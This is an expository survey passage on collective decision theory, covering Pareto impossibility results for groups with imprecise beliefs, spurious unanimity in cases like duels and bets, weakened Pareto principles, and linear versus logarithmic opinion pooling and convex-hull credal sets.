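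To see why, suppose the Commission also treated 30% as plausible. Britain gains 65 units of utility from a bet if warming reaches 4°C and loses 35 otherwise, and the stakes don't matter to France, so France is indifferent. Britain expects to gain at least 5 units under every probability it considers plausible, so the Pareto principle requires the Commission to find the bet at least as good as no bet. But at 30%, Britain's expected loss is 5 units, so the Commission can't rank the bet that way. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* generalizes this argument in a short proof, which uses a suitable bet to exclude any prior outside the set of a member with positive weight.

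Danan and colleagues note that the theorem lets members differ in both tastes and beliefs without anyone being ignored, as long as their credal sets overlap. The sets might well overlap if each member has seen a different but compatible part of the evidence, or if all of them start from the same model and don't fully trust it. The group's beliefs are then at least as precise as those of any member who isn't ignored. The group may even pick a single prior from the overlap and become a Bayesian.

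If France's range were 10% to 30%, however, the overlap would be empty and the Commission would have to give one government no weight. Bayesians with different priors are always in this position, because each one's credal set contains a single distribution. If a Bayesian member has any weight, the group must adopt that member's prior. A group made up entirely of Bayesians with different priors must therefore copy one member's preferences, which are complete.

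So making the group's beliefs imprecise is not enough to avoid the theorem. The unanimity ordering avoids it because it also leaves the group's values imprecise and keeps each member's probabilities paired with that member's utilities. Danan and colleagues instead apply the Pareto principle only to acts whose outcomes all the members value alike.

### Degrees of plausibility and shared refusals

A credal set only divides priors into plausible and implausible ones. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* also considers members who regard some priors as more plausible than others. Their *variational Bewley preferences* assign each prior $p$ a tolerance $c(p) \geq 0$. An agent weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ if, under every prior $p$, the expected utility of $f$ is at most $c(p)$ below that of $g$. The most plausible priors have a tolerance of zero, and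 the agent ignores any prior with an infinite tolerance.

Even with these finer distinctions, the full Pareto principle requires all members with positive weight to share a most plausible prior. It isn't enough for them to take each other's favourite priors fairly seriously. The principle requires the group's tolerance for every prior to be at least as large as each member's tolerance multiplied by that member's weight. The group must give at least one prior a tolerance of zero, which marks it as most plausible, so every member with positive weight must give that prior a tolerance of zero too.

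Suppose France finds 45% the single most plausible figure and Britain finds 46%, and each takes the other's figure almost as seriously as its own. The Commission still has to ignore one government. If they had held ordinary credal sets, those sets could have overlapped substantially. Variational preferences can be intransitive, which a group may not want in its own judgements. Restricting the group to ordinary Bewley preferences, which are always transitive, doesn't remove the impossibility, because the group's priors would still have to be among the most plausible ones for every member with positive weight.

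Members can also agree in declining to rank two acts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* studies the consequences of requiring a group to respect this kind of agreement, so that it can find $f$ at least as good as $g$ only if some member does. In one example, two politicians both put the probability of an event between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give the first politician 30 units of utility if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the second the reverse. The status quo gives both zero.

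The first politician expects 10 units from the reform at a probability of 0.8, and the second expects the same at 0.2, so neither is prepared to call the status quo at least as good as the reform. But a group that adds up their utilities with equal weights gets −40 from the reform whatever happens, so it must prefer the status quo. The group therefore makes a comparison that both members decline to make, even though their credal sets are identical. In general, a group that adds up weighted utilities can avoid this only if one member's tastes prevail or all the members with weight share a single exact prior. The unanimity ordering always avoids it, because it ranks one act at least as high as another only when every member does.

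### Choosing without a ranking

A group that keeps the unanimity ordering still has to act when its members disagree. Levi (1982) argues in *Conflict and Social Agency* that individuals face the same problem. He recalls Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The man has to decide, but he needn't believe that his choice is best all things considered. Levi holds that the same standards of rationality apply to groups and persons, so a government can also act before it has settled how to balance its citizens' interests. He thinks groups can keep trying to balance those interests but shouldn't invent a balance they cannot justify.

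Several rules could guide the choice. Suppose Amy and Bob share a purse again, and a dealer lets them buy the £1 bet on rain for 49p or sell it for 51p, but not both.

| Option | Amy's expected gain | Bob's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at 49p | −19p | +21p |
| Sell at 51p | +21p | −19p |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Bewley proposed that an agent keep the status quo unless it prefers an alternative under every distribution in its credal set. Amy and Bob would then do nothing. They would not pay 49p for the bet, but if they already owned it, they would not sell it for 51p. Their choices depend on what they start with, and a series of such refusals can cost them money.

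*Maximality* is more permissive. It allows an option unless the group prefers another available one, so it allows all three here. The group doesn't prefer buying or selling to doing nothing, because Amy objects to buying and Bob objects to selling.

E-admissibility excludes doing nothing. Buying has a positive expected gain at any probability of rain above 0.49, and selling does at any probability below 0.51, so at least one of the two deals is always better than nothing. The pair could also toss a fair coin to decide between buying and selling, and each of them expects to gain 1p from that. Once the coin toss is available, both prefer it to doing nothing, so maximality excludes doing nothing too. This makes it seem less odd that the pair should have to take a risk when they can't agree which one to take.

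Danan and colleagues give the general result behind this example. If a group has one utility function and a convex credal set, and can randomise among any of its options, every maximal option has the highest expected utility under some distribution in the set. The choice between maximality and E-admissibility therefore matters mainly when the group can't randomise.

When members have different utilities, E-admissibility can exclude sensible compromises. Suppose Amy and Bob have separate purses and can give £1 to Amy, £1 to Bob, or 90p to each. If we count only the members' own probability-utility pairs, 90p each is not E-admissible, because Amy prefers the first option and Bob the second. Including Levi's averages makes it E-admissible, since an equal average of their utilities favours 90p each. So the averages that caused trouble for Dick and Jane are useful when members disagree only about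 values. Maximality allows the compromise in both cases, and it never allows an option if everyone prefers another available one.

### A second criterion

These rules often leave more than one option, so a group may want a further criterion. Levi suggests *security*, which compares options by their worst outcomes. He illustrates it with a problem from the economist Maurice Allais, in which someone draws a ball from an urn and has to choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

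| Option | Red (1 ball) | White (89 balls) | Blue (10 balls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
| C | $1 million | nothing | $1 million |
| D | nothing | nothing | $5 million |

Many people choose A and D. No Bayesian can strictly prefer A to B and D to C, because both choices depend on whether going from nothing to $1 million is worth more than ten times as much as going from $1 million to $5 million. If it is, A and C are better, and if it is worth less than that, B and D are better.

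Levi considers someone who hasn't settled this question and so can't rank the options in either pair. A has a better worst outcome than B. The worst outcomes of C and D are equal, but D's next-worst outcome is better. Someone choosing by security therefore picks A and D, despite preferring neither to its alternative. Two business partners who disagreed about the same ratio could choose A and D for the same reason. Their choices would look inconsistent to anyone who assumed that each choice expressed a preference.

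The group's choice can depend on when it applies security. If Amy and Bob compared the options in the dealer's offer only by their worst cases, they would do nothing. Levi would rule out doing nothing, because he applies security only to options that are already E-admissible.

A group could also use a further criterion to complete its ranking. For a group with one utility function and a credal set $P$, Danan and colleagues consider rules that give each act the value

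$$V(f) = \alpha(f)\,\min_{p \in P} EU_p(f) + \big(1 - \alpha(f)\big)\,\max_{p \in P} EU_p(f)$$

where $\alpha(f)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how cautiously the group judges $f$. They show that any transitive way of completing the ranking takes this form, given a mild continuity condition. (Not every choice of $\alpha$ is acceptable, since some would reverse preferences that the group already has.)

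Suppose Amy and Bob share a purse and keep every probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.7. With $\alpha = 1$ for every act, they refuse both to buy and to sell the bet at 50p, because each deal has a worst expected result of −20p. Their preferences are now complete but don't rest on one prior. With $\alpha = 1/2$, they rank all bets on rain exactly as a Bayesian with a probability of 0.5 would. So whether they behave as a single Bayesian can depend on how cautious they choose to be. Dick and Jane can't use this formula until they agree on a utility function, and any compromise between their utilities would override some of the preferences they share.

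## Should a unanimous preference count when it rests on opposite beliefs?

Dick and Jane agree that $f$ is better than $g$, but they disagree in both their beliefs and their values. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*, meaning agreement that exists only because differences in belief and in values cancel out, and argued that a group has little reason to respect it. If he is right, the impossibility theorems depend on an assumption that groups needn't accept, and a single Bayesian may be able to represent several who disagree.

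### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the objection with two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn. Either can still back down. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to having no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man who expects to win with probability $p$ therefore expects the duel to be worth

$$p - 5(1-p) = 6p - 5$$

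which is positive if $p$ is above 5/6. Each man is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85% the duel is worth 0.1 to him, so both men want to fight.

If they shared a belief about who would win, at least one of them would back down, because they can't both have a chance above 5/6. Their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins, compared with 0 if they go home. The ex ante Pareto principle nonetheless requires the group to prefer the duel. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that it shouldn't take place.

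The same pattern can occur in politics. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, imagines citizens who unanimously want their state to leave a union. Some want the state to be more open to the wider world and the others want it to be more isolated, and each group thinks that independence would bring what it wants.

Economists have responded by weakening the Pareto principle so that fewer agreements count.

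### Agreement about the chances

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the principle only to acts whose outcomes have the same probabilities for every member. For instance, the duellists disagree about the odds in the duel but may agree about those of a coin toss. If every member is indifferent between two such acts, the group must be too. A group that is itself Bayesian meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probability distribution is a weighted sum of their distributions.

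The result about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again, because acts whose outcomes have agreed probabilities work like lotteries. The result about probabilities is more surprising, since the condition doesn't involve the events on which members disagree. The proof starts with an event that every member gives a probability of 1/2. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of 1/2.

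Now suppose that every member considers two events $B$ and $C$ equally likely, although one member may give both 0.3 and another 0.7, and that the group considers $B$ more likely than $C$. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler assume that events can be divided as finely as we like, so there is an event to which the group and every member each give the average of their own probabilities that $B$ happens and that $C$ does not. Every member gives this event a probability of 1/2, but the group gives it more, which we have just ruled out. So the group's probability for an event can depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. A similar argument shows that the dependence is linear.

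With equal weights, the group gives each duellist an even chance and values either result at −2, so it refuses the duel. But the condition doesn't require equal weights. It allows a dictator and even negative weights, and excluding them requires stronger conditions.

### Agreement based on different evidence

Members can also agree about the chances by accident. Suppose two detectives start with the same prior about a burglary, 10% for Dana and 30% each for Alan, Beth and Carl. One detective learns that the burglar was Alan or Dana, and the other learns that it was Beth or Dana. Each now gives Dana a probability of 25%, so given a plan that works unless Dana did it and a plan that works only if she did, both prefer the first. A group that averages their probabilities has the same preference, even though their combined evidence proves that Dana did it.

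Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, give an example with this structure and call the problem *complementary ignorance*, a name they credit to Mongin and Pivato. They avoid it by counting agreement only about events to which people with very different beliefs assign almost the same probability. Amy and Bob may disagree about how much rain will fall tomorrow, but both will say the chance that the sixth decimal place of the amount is even is close to 1/2. Henri Poincaré used this idea to explain why we can assign odds at roulette without knowing exactly how the wheel works. Learning that tomorrow will be wet hardly affects anyone's view of the sixth decimal place, so new evidence is much less likely to create this kind of agreement by accident.

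Strictly, the principle covers sequences of acts that depend on finer and finer events, and requires only that the group not end up with the opposite preference to its members. This is enough to make the group's utility function a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. The principle does not constrain the group's beliefs, which Pivato and Tchouante consider an advantage. Weighing people's interests is an ethical question, unlike deciding what to believe, so they see no reason why one theorem should answer both.

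Dietrich restricts the Pareto principle further, to cases in which members have the same probability for every event. This barely constrains groups whose members disagree, so he also requires that, if all the members learn something, the group's new preferences match its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.

He illustrates this with another duel, between a cautious man, who assigns a utility of 1 to winning and −5 to dying, and a reckless man, who assigns 1 to winning and 0 to dying. If the reckless man has a superior weapon, he will win. Otherwise the stronger man will win.

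| | Cautious man is stronger | Reckless man is stronger | Reckless man has the superior weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious man's probability | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Reckless man's probability | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Both men want to fight, and both still want to after they learn that there is no superior weapon. The next table shows how much the duel is worth to a group that weights the men's utilities equally. The logarithmic pool is the geometric average of their probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

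| | Before the news | After it, pooling the men's new opinions | After it, updating the group's old opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | −0.75 | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| Logarithmic pool | −0.74 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

A group that uses the linear pool would plan to fight if there turned out to be no superior weapon, but would refuse on learning that there is none. A group that changes its plans like this can lose money to anyone who anticipates the change. With the logarithmic pool, the order of pooling and updating makes no difference. Dietrich proves that, if members' values stay fixed and the group's preferences depend continuously on theirs, only rules that average utilities linearly and probabilities geometrically meet his requirements. (The theorem assumes that all members consider at least one state possible, and it fails when there are exactly two states.) A logarithmic pool also solves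 the burglary, because at least one detective has ruled out each suspect except Dana.

The drawback is that the group respects even fewer agreements. Dietrich conjectures that adding Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition to his own would force the group to take all its beliefs from one member.

### Agreement about what is good

Danan and colleagues take the opposite approach and count agreement where members share values. Two acts are *common-taste* acts if all the members' utility functions match over the possible outcomes, apart from the choice of scale. Bets made for Amy and Bob's shared purse are common-taste acts. If both prefer one bet to another with the same prize, both think it more likely to pay out, and each would still prefer it after taking the other's beliefs into account.

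When the Pareto principle is applied only to such acts, the group's utility function must still be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. The group's credal set must lie within the convex hull of all the priors that any member considers plausible. The full principle is much stricter, because it requires every member with weight to find each of the group's priors plausible. In the climate example, where France's range was 10% to 50% and Britain's was 40% to 60%, the European Commission can use any probability or range within 10% to 60%. If France's range stopped at 30%, the limits would be the same, and the Commission could choose 35%, which neither government would consider plausible.

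Pivato and Tchouante reach the same conclusion about beliefs from an even narrower principle. It covers only acts with two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees which outcome is better, and it does not determine the group's values.

The convex hull gives the group so much freedom that the Commission could adopt 15% and ignore the range from 40% to 50%, although both governments find every figure in that range plausible. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura rule this out by having the group decline to make a comparison when all its members decline. This requirement caused the trouble with Ann and a different Bob, the two politicians with opposite stakes in a reform, when it was applied to all acts. Kurata and Nakamura regard the politicians' refusal to endorse the status quo as another spurious agreement. The two have the same credal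 set, but Ann refuses because the probability of the event might be 0.8, and Bob because it might be 0.2.

They therefore keep the requirement only for common-taste acts. Suppose *both* politicians would gain 30 units from the reform if the event happens and lose 70 if it doesn't, which makes the reform worthwhile at a probability of 0.7 or more. Ann now puts the probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither is prepared to call the reform at least as good as the status quo. The convex hull would let the group adopt 0.8 and prefer the reform, but the new requirement would not.

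Whichever prior we pick from each member's set, the group's set must contain some weighted average of the priors we picked. In this sense, the group may not discard any combination of its members' priors. Here the group must keep some probability between 0.6 and 0.3 to satisfy the rule for that combination, and one such probability is enough for every other combination. The Commission, by contrast, has to keep the whole range from 40% to 50%, because we could pick any figure in this range for both governments, and the only average of a figure with itself is that figure.

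### A belief that everyone could have held

People who disagree about both facts and values sometimes make sensible deals. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, try to distinguish such deals from bets. In one of their examples, two investors each have a dollar and disagree about whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One puts the probability at 2/3 and the other at 1/3. If they bet their dollars on it, each expects to end up with $1.33.

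In another example, Agnes has an idea for a start-up that will net $10 million if it succeeds and lose a $1 million investment if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, puts the chance at 30% but supplies the million in return for half the profit. They disagree more than the oil investors do, but each would accept the deal even with the other's belief, because Barry expects to gain at any probability above 1/6 and Agnes risks nothing.

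Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler count a unanimous preference only if there is a single probability distribution under which every member with a stake in the choice would have that preference. The start-up passes this test. The oil bet fails because one investor needs a probability above 1/2 and the other needs one below 1/2. Dick and Jane's preference for $f$ also fails. Dick values $r$ so little that he prefers $f$ only if the probability of $E$ is below about 0.17, while Jane prefers it only if the probability is above about 0.23.

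One can apply the test without knowing anyone's actual beliefs. A suitable distribution exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the members who have a stake, the weighted sum of their utilities is higher under the preferred act in at least one state. The duel fails the test because, with equal weights, the sum is lower with a duel than without one, whoever wins.

The hypothetical distribution need not resemble anything the members believe. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler defend this by arguing that if members disagree, at least one is wrong, and perhaps all are. But they acknowledge that if we add a state in which fighting a duel brings both men eternal bliss, the duel passes the test, even though both men are certain that this state won't occur. The result therefore depends on which states we include.

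One remedy, proposed by Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong, is to rank one act above another only if it gives a higher expected weighted sum of the members' utilities under every distribution in the convex hull of their beliefs. The resulting ranking is incomplete, as *Robust Social Planning* (2025) notes. Another remedy is to ask whether members would still agree if they exchanged beliefs, as Agnes and Barry would. Kurata and Nakamura show that a principle based on such exchanges limits the group's beliefs and values in the same way as the common-taste principle, while also covering members whose values differ slightly. Dick and Jane fail the exchange test as well, because with each other's beliefs they would have the opinions of Tom and Mary, who both prefer $g$.

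Even a group that averages everything can reject an agreement that passes the no-betting test. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler give an example with three states, which we can describe as a swap between two traders:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amelia's gain | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.1 |
| Amelia's probabilities | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |
| Bruce's gain | −1 | +1 | 0 | +0.025 |
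| Bruce's probabilities | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.375 | |

Both want the swap, and both would still want it if they shared the probabilities 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3. But their gains add up to +1 in state 2 and −1 in state 3, and the average of their actual probabilities is higher for state 3 than for state 2. A group that gives equal weight to their beliefs and equal weight to their gains therefore refuses the swap. The no-betting test is useful for examining a particular agreement, but it doesn't specify how the group should form its own beliefs.

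### One prior or a set?

| Agreement counts when members… | What the group may believe |
|---|---|
| agree about the chances | a weighted sum of their priors |
| agree on every probability, and the group must update by Bayes' rule | a logarithmic pool |
| almost agree because the events are fine enough | anything |
| value the outcomes alike | any prior or set in the convex hull |
| value the outcomes alike, including agreement in declining to compare | at least one average of every combination of priors |
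| could all have the preference under one shared belief | no rule for forming beliefs |

If the members are Bayesians, each of these principles allows the group to have a single prior. The no-betting principle allows it at least when the group copies one member, since that satisfies even the full Pareto principle. Dietrich requires a single prior because he assumes that the group must be a Bayesian. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler assume this too, though a set of linear pools would respect the same agreements, because all the pools assign an event the same probability when the members agree on its probability. The principles that place the group's beliefs in the convex hull allow either a single prior or a set.

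Only Kurata and Nakamura's principle can require the group to use a set of probabilities, and only if some members have imprecise beliefs. It does so for France and Britain, whose ranges overlap. If France's range stopped at 30%, any single figure from 30% to 40% would satisfy the principle. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong's criterion always uses the whole hull, but that is part of its definition and doesn't follow from a weaker Pareto principle.

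Despite the impossibility theorems, a group of disagreeing Bayesians can have precise beliefs if it is willing to override spurious agreements. It can average its members' probabilities and utilities and become a single Bayesian, but it will then sometimes choose an act that every member expects to be worse than an available alternative.

### Adults who want to bet

Overriding people in this way can seem paternalistic. The oil investors are adults, each knows that the other disagrees, and both still want to bet. A unanimous preference can matter because it is evidence that an act will be good for the members, and opposite beliefs weaken that evidence. It can also matter because the members have a right to decide, which they keep even when their beliefs are opposed.

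Most of the weakened principles don't contradict this, since a group can decline to call a bet an improvement without forbidding it. But Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler suggest that lawmakers might reasonably limit financial trades that are close to pure betting. They imagine a regulator who asks a pension fund and an investment bank to name one belief under which neither would lose from their deal. They find such limits most compelling when institutions manage other people's money. The charge of paternalism is weak in that case, because the fund's managers want the bet and the pensioners may not know about it.

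When people bet their own money, the answer depends more on what probabilities are. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler object that the investors' two probabilities are incompatible, so at least one investor is mistaken. They can't object that the investors are confused, because they assume that the investors are fully rational. Someone who thinks that a probability only expresses a person's own confidence can deny that either investor is mistaken. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler take a position between that view and the view that probabilities are objective. They know of no objective way to measure the probability that oil will cost more than $100, but they think that people can sensibly argue about it and try to persuade one another.

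Dietrich finds a more radical reply in work by the economist Yves Sprumont. If we refuse to treat beliefs as separate from choices, we can't call any agreement spurious, and the full Pareto principle returns. We can't tell from choices alone what the duellists believe. A man who is 85% sure of winning, with utilities of 1 for winning and −5 for losing, values the duel exactly as much as a man who gives himself an even chance and has utilities of 1.7 and −1.5. So both duellists could believe that their chances are even. To say that they disagree about the facts, we have to assume that their utilities don't depend on which of them is stronger. That assumption seems reasonable for a duel, but it may be less clear for a choice about health or war.

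The case for overriding an agreement also depends on what the group stands to lose. The plan that pays £1 to Amy if tomorrow is dry and to Bob if it rains fails the no-betting test, like the duel, because no shared belief would lead both to prefer it to an even split. But Amy and Bob together always receive the full pound, whereas someone always dies in the duel. If we care about the total, we have a strong reason to refuse the duel and hardly any to refuse the plan, unless losing the bet would hurt one of them more than winning would help the other.

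The charge of paternalism is more serious when the members set up the group to serve them. If they already know what they disagree about, each expects to do worse under a rule that blocks bets they both want. People who don't yet know what they will disagree about might choose differently. For example, someone who expects to win only half of his duels expects to lose 2 units of utility per duel, so he would welcome a rule that stopped him from fighting.

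## Should conflicting probabilities be averaged or kept as a set?

A group that overrides spurious agreements still has to decide what to believe, and most of the weakened Pareto principles let it use either one prior or a set of priors. To compare these options, we can suppose that the members all want the same thing, as Amy and Bob do when they share a purse. Statisticians call combining people's probabilities *opinion pooling*. They have studied it for decades without agreeing on a method, and *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) notes that none is uniformly best.

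### Two averages and a set

In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. With equal weights, the linear pool (the arithmetic average) is 50%. If the third epidemiologist mostly works on other diseases and gets half as much weight as each of the others, the pool is 46%.

The logarithmic pool multiplies instead of adding. With non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, it gives each state $s$ the probability

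$$P(s) = \frac{\prod_i p_i(s)^{w_i}}{\sum_t \prod_i p_i(t)^{w_i}}$$

and the probability of an event is the sum over the states in which it happens. For the epidemiologists, the geometric averages are 0.438 for success and 0.458 for failure. These don't add up to 1, so we divide each by their sum, which gives success a probability of about 49%. When there are only two states, this amounts to averaging the logarithms of the members' odds.

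The convex hull contains every linear pool, one for each choice of weights. For the epidemiologists, it runs from 20% to 70%. Either average would give the group a single prior, while the hull leaves the group's preferences incomplete.

### Evidence that everyone sees

Suppose two engineers, Nina and Owen, disagree about whether a turbine blade has a crack. Nina puts the probability at 0.8 and Owen puts it at 0.2. They then see a test result that both agree is four times as likely if there is a crack as if there isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each engineer's odds by four. Nina's odds go from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 0.94, and Owen's go from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5.

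| | Before the test | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Convex hull | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.94 |

A pooling method is *externally Bayesian* if it gives the same result whether opinions are pooled before or after they are updated on evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a case where this matters. A court wants to know how likely a company's board thought it was that a product would injure someone, because the company is liable if the board's collective probability was high enough. If the threshold were 0.75 and the board had opinions like Nina's and Owen's, whether the company was liable under linear pooling would depend on which step came first.

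The logarithmic pool avoids this problem because its weights add up to 1. If $L(s)$ is the probability of the evidence in state $s$, then

$$\prod_i \big(p_i(s)\,L(s)\big)^{w_i} = L(s)\prod_i p_i(s)^{w_i}$$

so the evidence changes the pool exactly as it would change one Bayesian's opinion. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that, under a condition on how the pool treats each state, no other method is externally Bayesian.

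A group that prefers linear pools can avoid the problem by changing its weights. Nina thought the test result more likely than Owen did, by a ratio of 0.68 to 0.32. If the group takes these numbers as its new weights, the linear pool of the updated opinions is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5, which is 0.80 again. Elkin and Pettigrew find this sensible, because a member who did better at predicting the evidence has earned more influence. But the group has to keep track of the weights, because if it simply averages its members' current beliefs, it will keep contradicting its own plans.

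The hull includes the linear pools for all weights, so it doesn't matter that updating changes the weights. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* (Stewart and Ojea Quintana, 2018) proves that updating every distribution in the hull always gives the hull of the members' updated opinions.

### Agreement about a single event

The logarithmic pool has a different weakness. Elkin and Pettigrew give an example with two forecasters who both put the chance of a dry day at 1/2. They disagree only about how hard it will rain if it does:

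| | Heavy rain | Light rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigo | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Stefan | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The logarithmic pool gives a dry day a probability of about 0.515, which is higher than either forecaster's. Geometric averages are smaller when the numbers are further apart, so disagreement about the two kinds of rain lowers the probability of each. Rescaling then raises the probability of a dry day. If the forecasters had treated rain as a single possibility, the pool would have given 1/2, so the answer depends on how finely the group divides up the possibilities.

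If the members agree on an event's probability, a linear pool keeps it. The pool's probability for an event also depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. A theorem from the early 1980s shows that, if there are at least three states, only linear pools have both properties. But a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if one member has all the weight. A method that produces a single prior can therefore have both properties and be externally Bayesian only if it adopts one member's prior, whereas the convex hull of the members' priors has all three properties.

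It isn't obvious that a group should look at each event separately. Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, imagine someone who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether he is an extraterrestrial. If one professor took the extraterrestrial theory seriously, we would probably stop trusting them about New Jersey too. A linear pool with fixed weights doesn't use this information.

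### Independent events

Now suppose there are two blades. Nina thinks each has a 0.8 chance of a crack, Owen thinks each has a 0.2 chance, and both treat the blades as independent. Nina gives a probability of 0.64 to cracks in both, and Owen gives 0.04. The linear pool averages these to 0.34. It also gives each blade a 0.5 chance of a crack, so if it treated the blades as independent, it would give 0.25 to cracks in both. Under the pool, a crack in one blade raises the probability of a crack in the other from 0.5 to 0.68, although neither engineer thinks a crack in one is evidence about the other.

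Sources disagree about whether the logarithmic pool does better. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) says that it succeeds where linear pooling fails, while Elkin and Pettigrew say that it preserves independence only if one member has all the weight. Both have a point. In this example the logarithmic pool gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, so the blades remain independent. But suppose we divide the case in which both blades have cracks by whether a bird strike was the cause, and that Nina thinks a bird strike 90% likely in that case and Owen 10%. The pool's probability for two cracks then falls to about 0.17, whereas independence would require about 0.20, the product of its probabilities for a crack in each blade.

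Seidenfeld uses a medical example to show how losing independence can affect decisions. One drug works only for patients with a certain allergy, and another only for patients without it. Two experts disagree about whether a patient has the allergy and about the weather in China, which both consider irrelevant to the patient.

| | Chance of the allergy | Chance of rain in China |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.4 | 0.2 |
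| Second expert | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, the linear pool gives the allergy a higher probability if it is raining in China. If success is worth 1 and checking the weather reduces the payoff by 0.01, the group's best plan is to check the weather and choose the drug accordingly. The group expects 0.55 from this plan and only 0.50 from either drug alone. Each expert expects 0.60 from the drug they favour, so both think the plan is a mistake.

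However, there is no alternative that both experts prefer to the plan. Each prefers the plan to the other's drug. Each also expects the weather to select the drug they favour, so the plan is more like a bet between them than a medical decision.

A group that uses the convex hull and allows every E-admissible option may choose this plan, because the hull contains the average. The plan is not E-admissible if the set contains only the two experts' distributions. That smaller set also preserves independence, while the hull only partly preserves it. In the blade example, the hull's range for a crack in one blade is 0.2 to 0.8 whether or not the engineers have found a crack in the other. But under some distributions in the hull, including the average, finding one crack changes the probability of the other.

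| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Convex hull | Members' distributions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a shared probability for an event | yes | not always | yes | yes |
| Externally Bayesian | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Keeps independence | no | not always | only for the range | yes |
| Gives one probability | yes | yes | no | no |

Elkin and Wheeler (2018), in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, call it irrational to lose independence by averaging. They consider two meteorologists who disagree about rain in Riga and about a biased coin. If the meteorologists average their probabilities for each combination of weather and coin toss but still treat the coin as irrelevant to the rain, they will have two incompatible sets of prices for bets.

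Elkin and Pettigrew work out the consequences in a similar case. A bookmaker buys a ticket on each of the four combinations of coin and weather, and each ticket pays $1,000 if it wins. By taking two prices from each set, he pays $947.50 for tickets that together are certain to pay $1,000. The group could protect itself by using only the averaged probabilities for the combinations. Elkin and Wheeler object that the group should then be willing to pay to see the coin before forecasting the weather.

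That would be silly for a coin and the weather, but it makes sense in other cases. Elkin and Wheeler themselves describe two urns that both contain 99 balls of one colour and one of the other. One person is sure that red is the common colour in both urns, and another is sure that it is white. Each initially treats a draw from the first urn as irrelevant to the second. Once they discover their disagreement, a red ball from the first urn should make both expect red from the second. The linear pool gives this result, raising the probability of red on the second draw from 0.5 to about 0.98. It treats the members as rival hypotheses, so evidence that supports one member on one question also supports that member on the others. This may be reasonable for Nina and Owen, since whoever is right about one blade is probably right about the other, but it isn't for the experts who disagree about China.

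### The case for keeping a set

An average hides how far the members disagree. Two engineers who both say 0.5 have the same linear pool as Nina and Owen, but a manager deciding whether to shut down the turbine would probably want to know whether her engineers agree. The set also lets her check whether a conclusion depends on the weights. After the test, for example, the probability of a crack is at least 0.5 under every weighting of Nina and Owen. Peter Walley, a statistician who developed much of the theory of imprecise probability, recommended sets for this kind of robustness check.

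Stewart and Ojea Quintana offer a more philosophical argument, taken from Levi. People who begin an inquiry together need common ground, and they may hope to reach a consensus at the end. If they disagree about whether a theory is true, they can start by suspending judgement. If they disagree about probabilities, they can do the same by keeping all their distributions available. An average may be a probability that nobody accepts, so it isn't common ground, and it doesn't come from new evidence. Stewart and Ojea Quintana regard it as a political compromise, like the result of a vote, though they add that a group may still have good reasons to adopt one.

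Suspending judgement by keeping the set of probabilities also keeps what the forecasters agree on. Elkin and Wheeler point out that if one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 and another gives 0.9, retreating to 1/2 would discard their agreement that rain is much more likely than heads on a fair coin. Levi requires the set to include the averages of its members, but Elkin and Wheeler don't, because averaging can destroy an agreement about independence.

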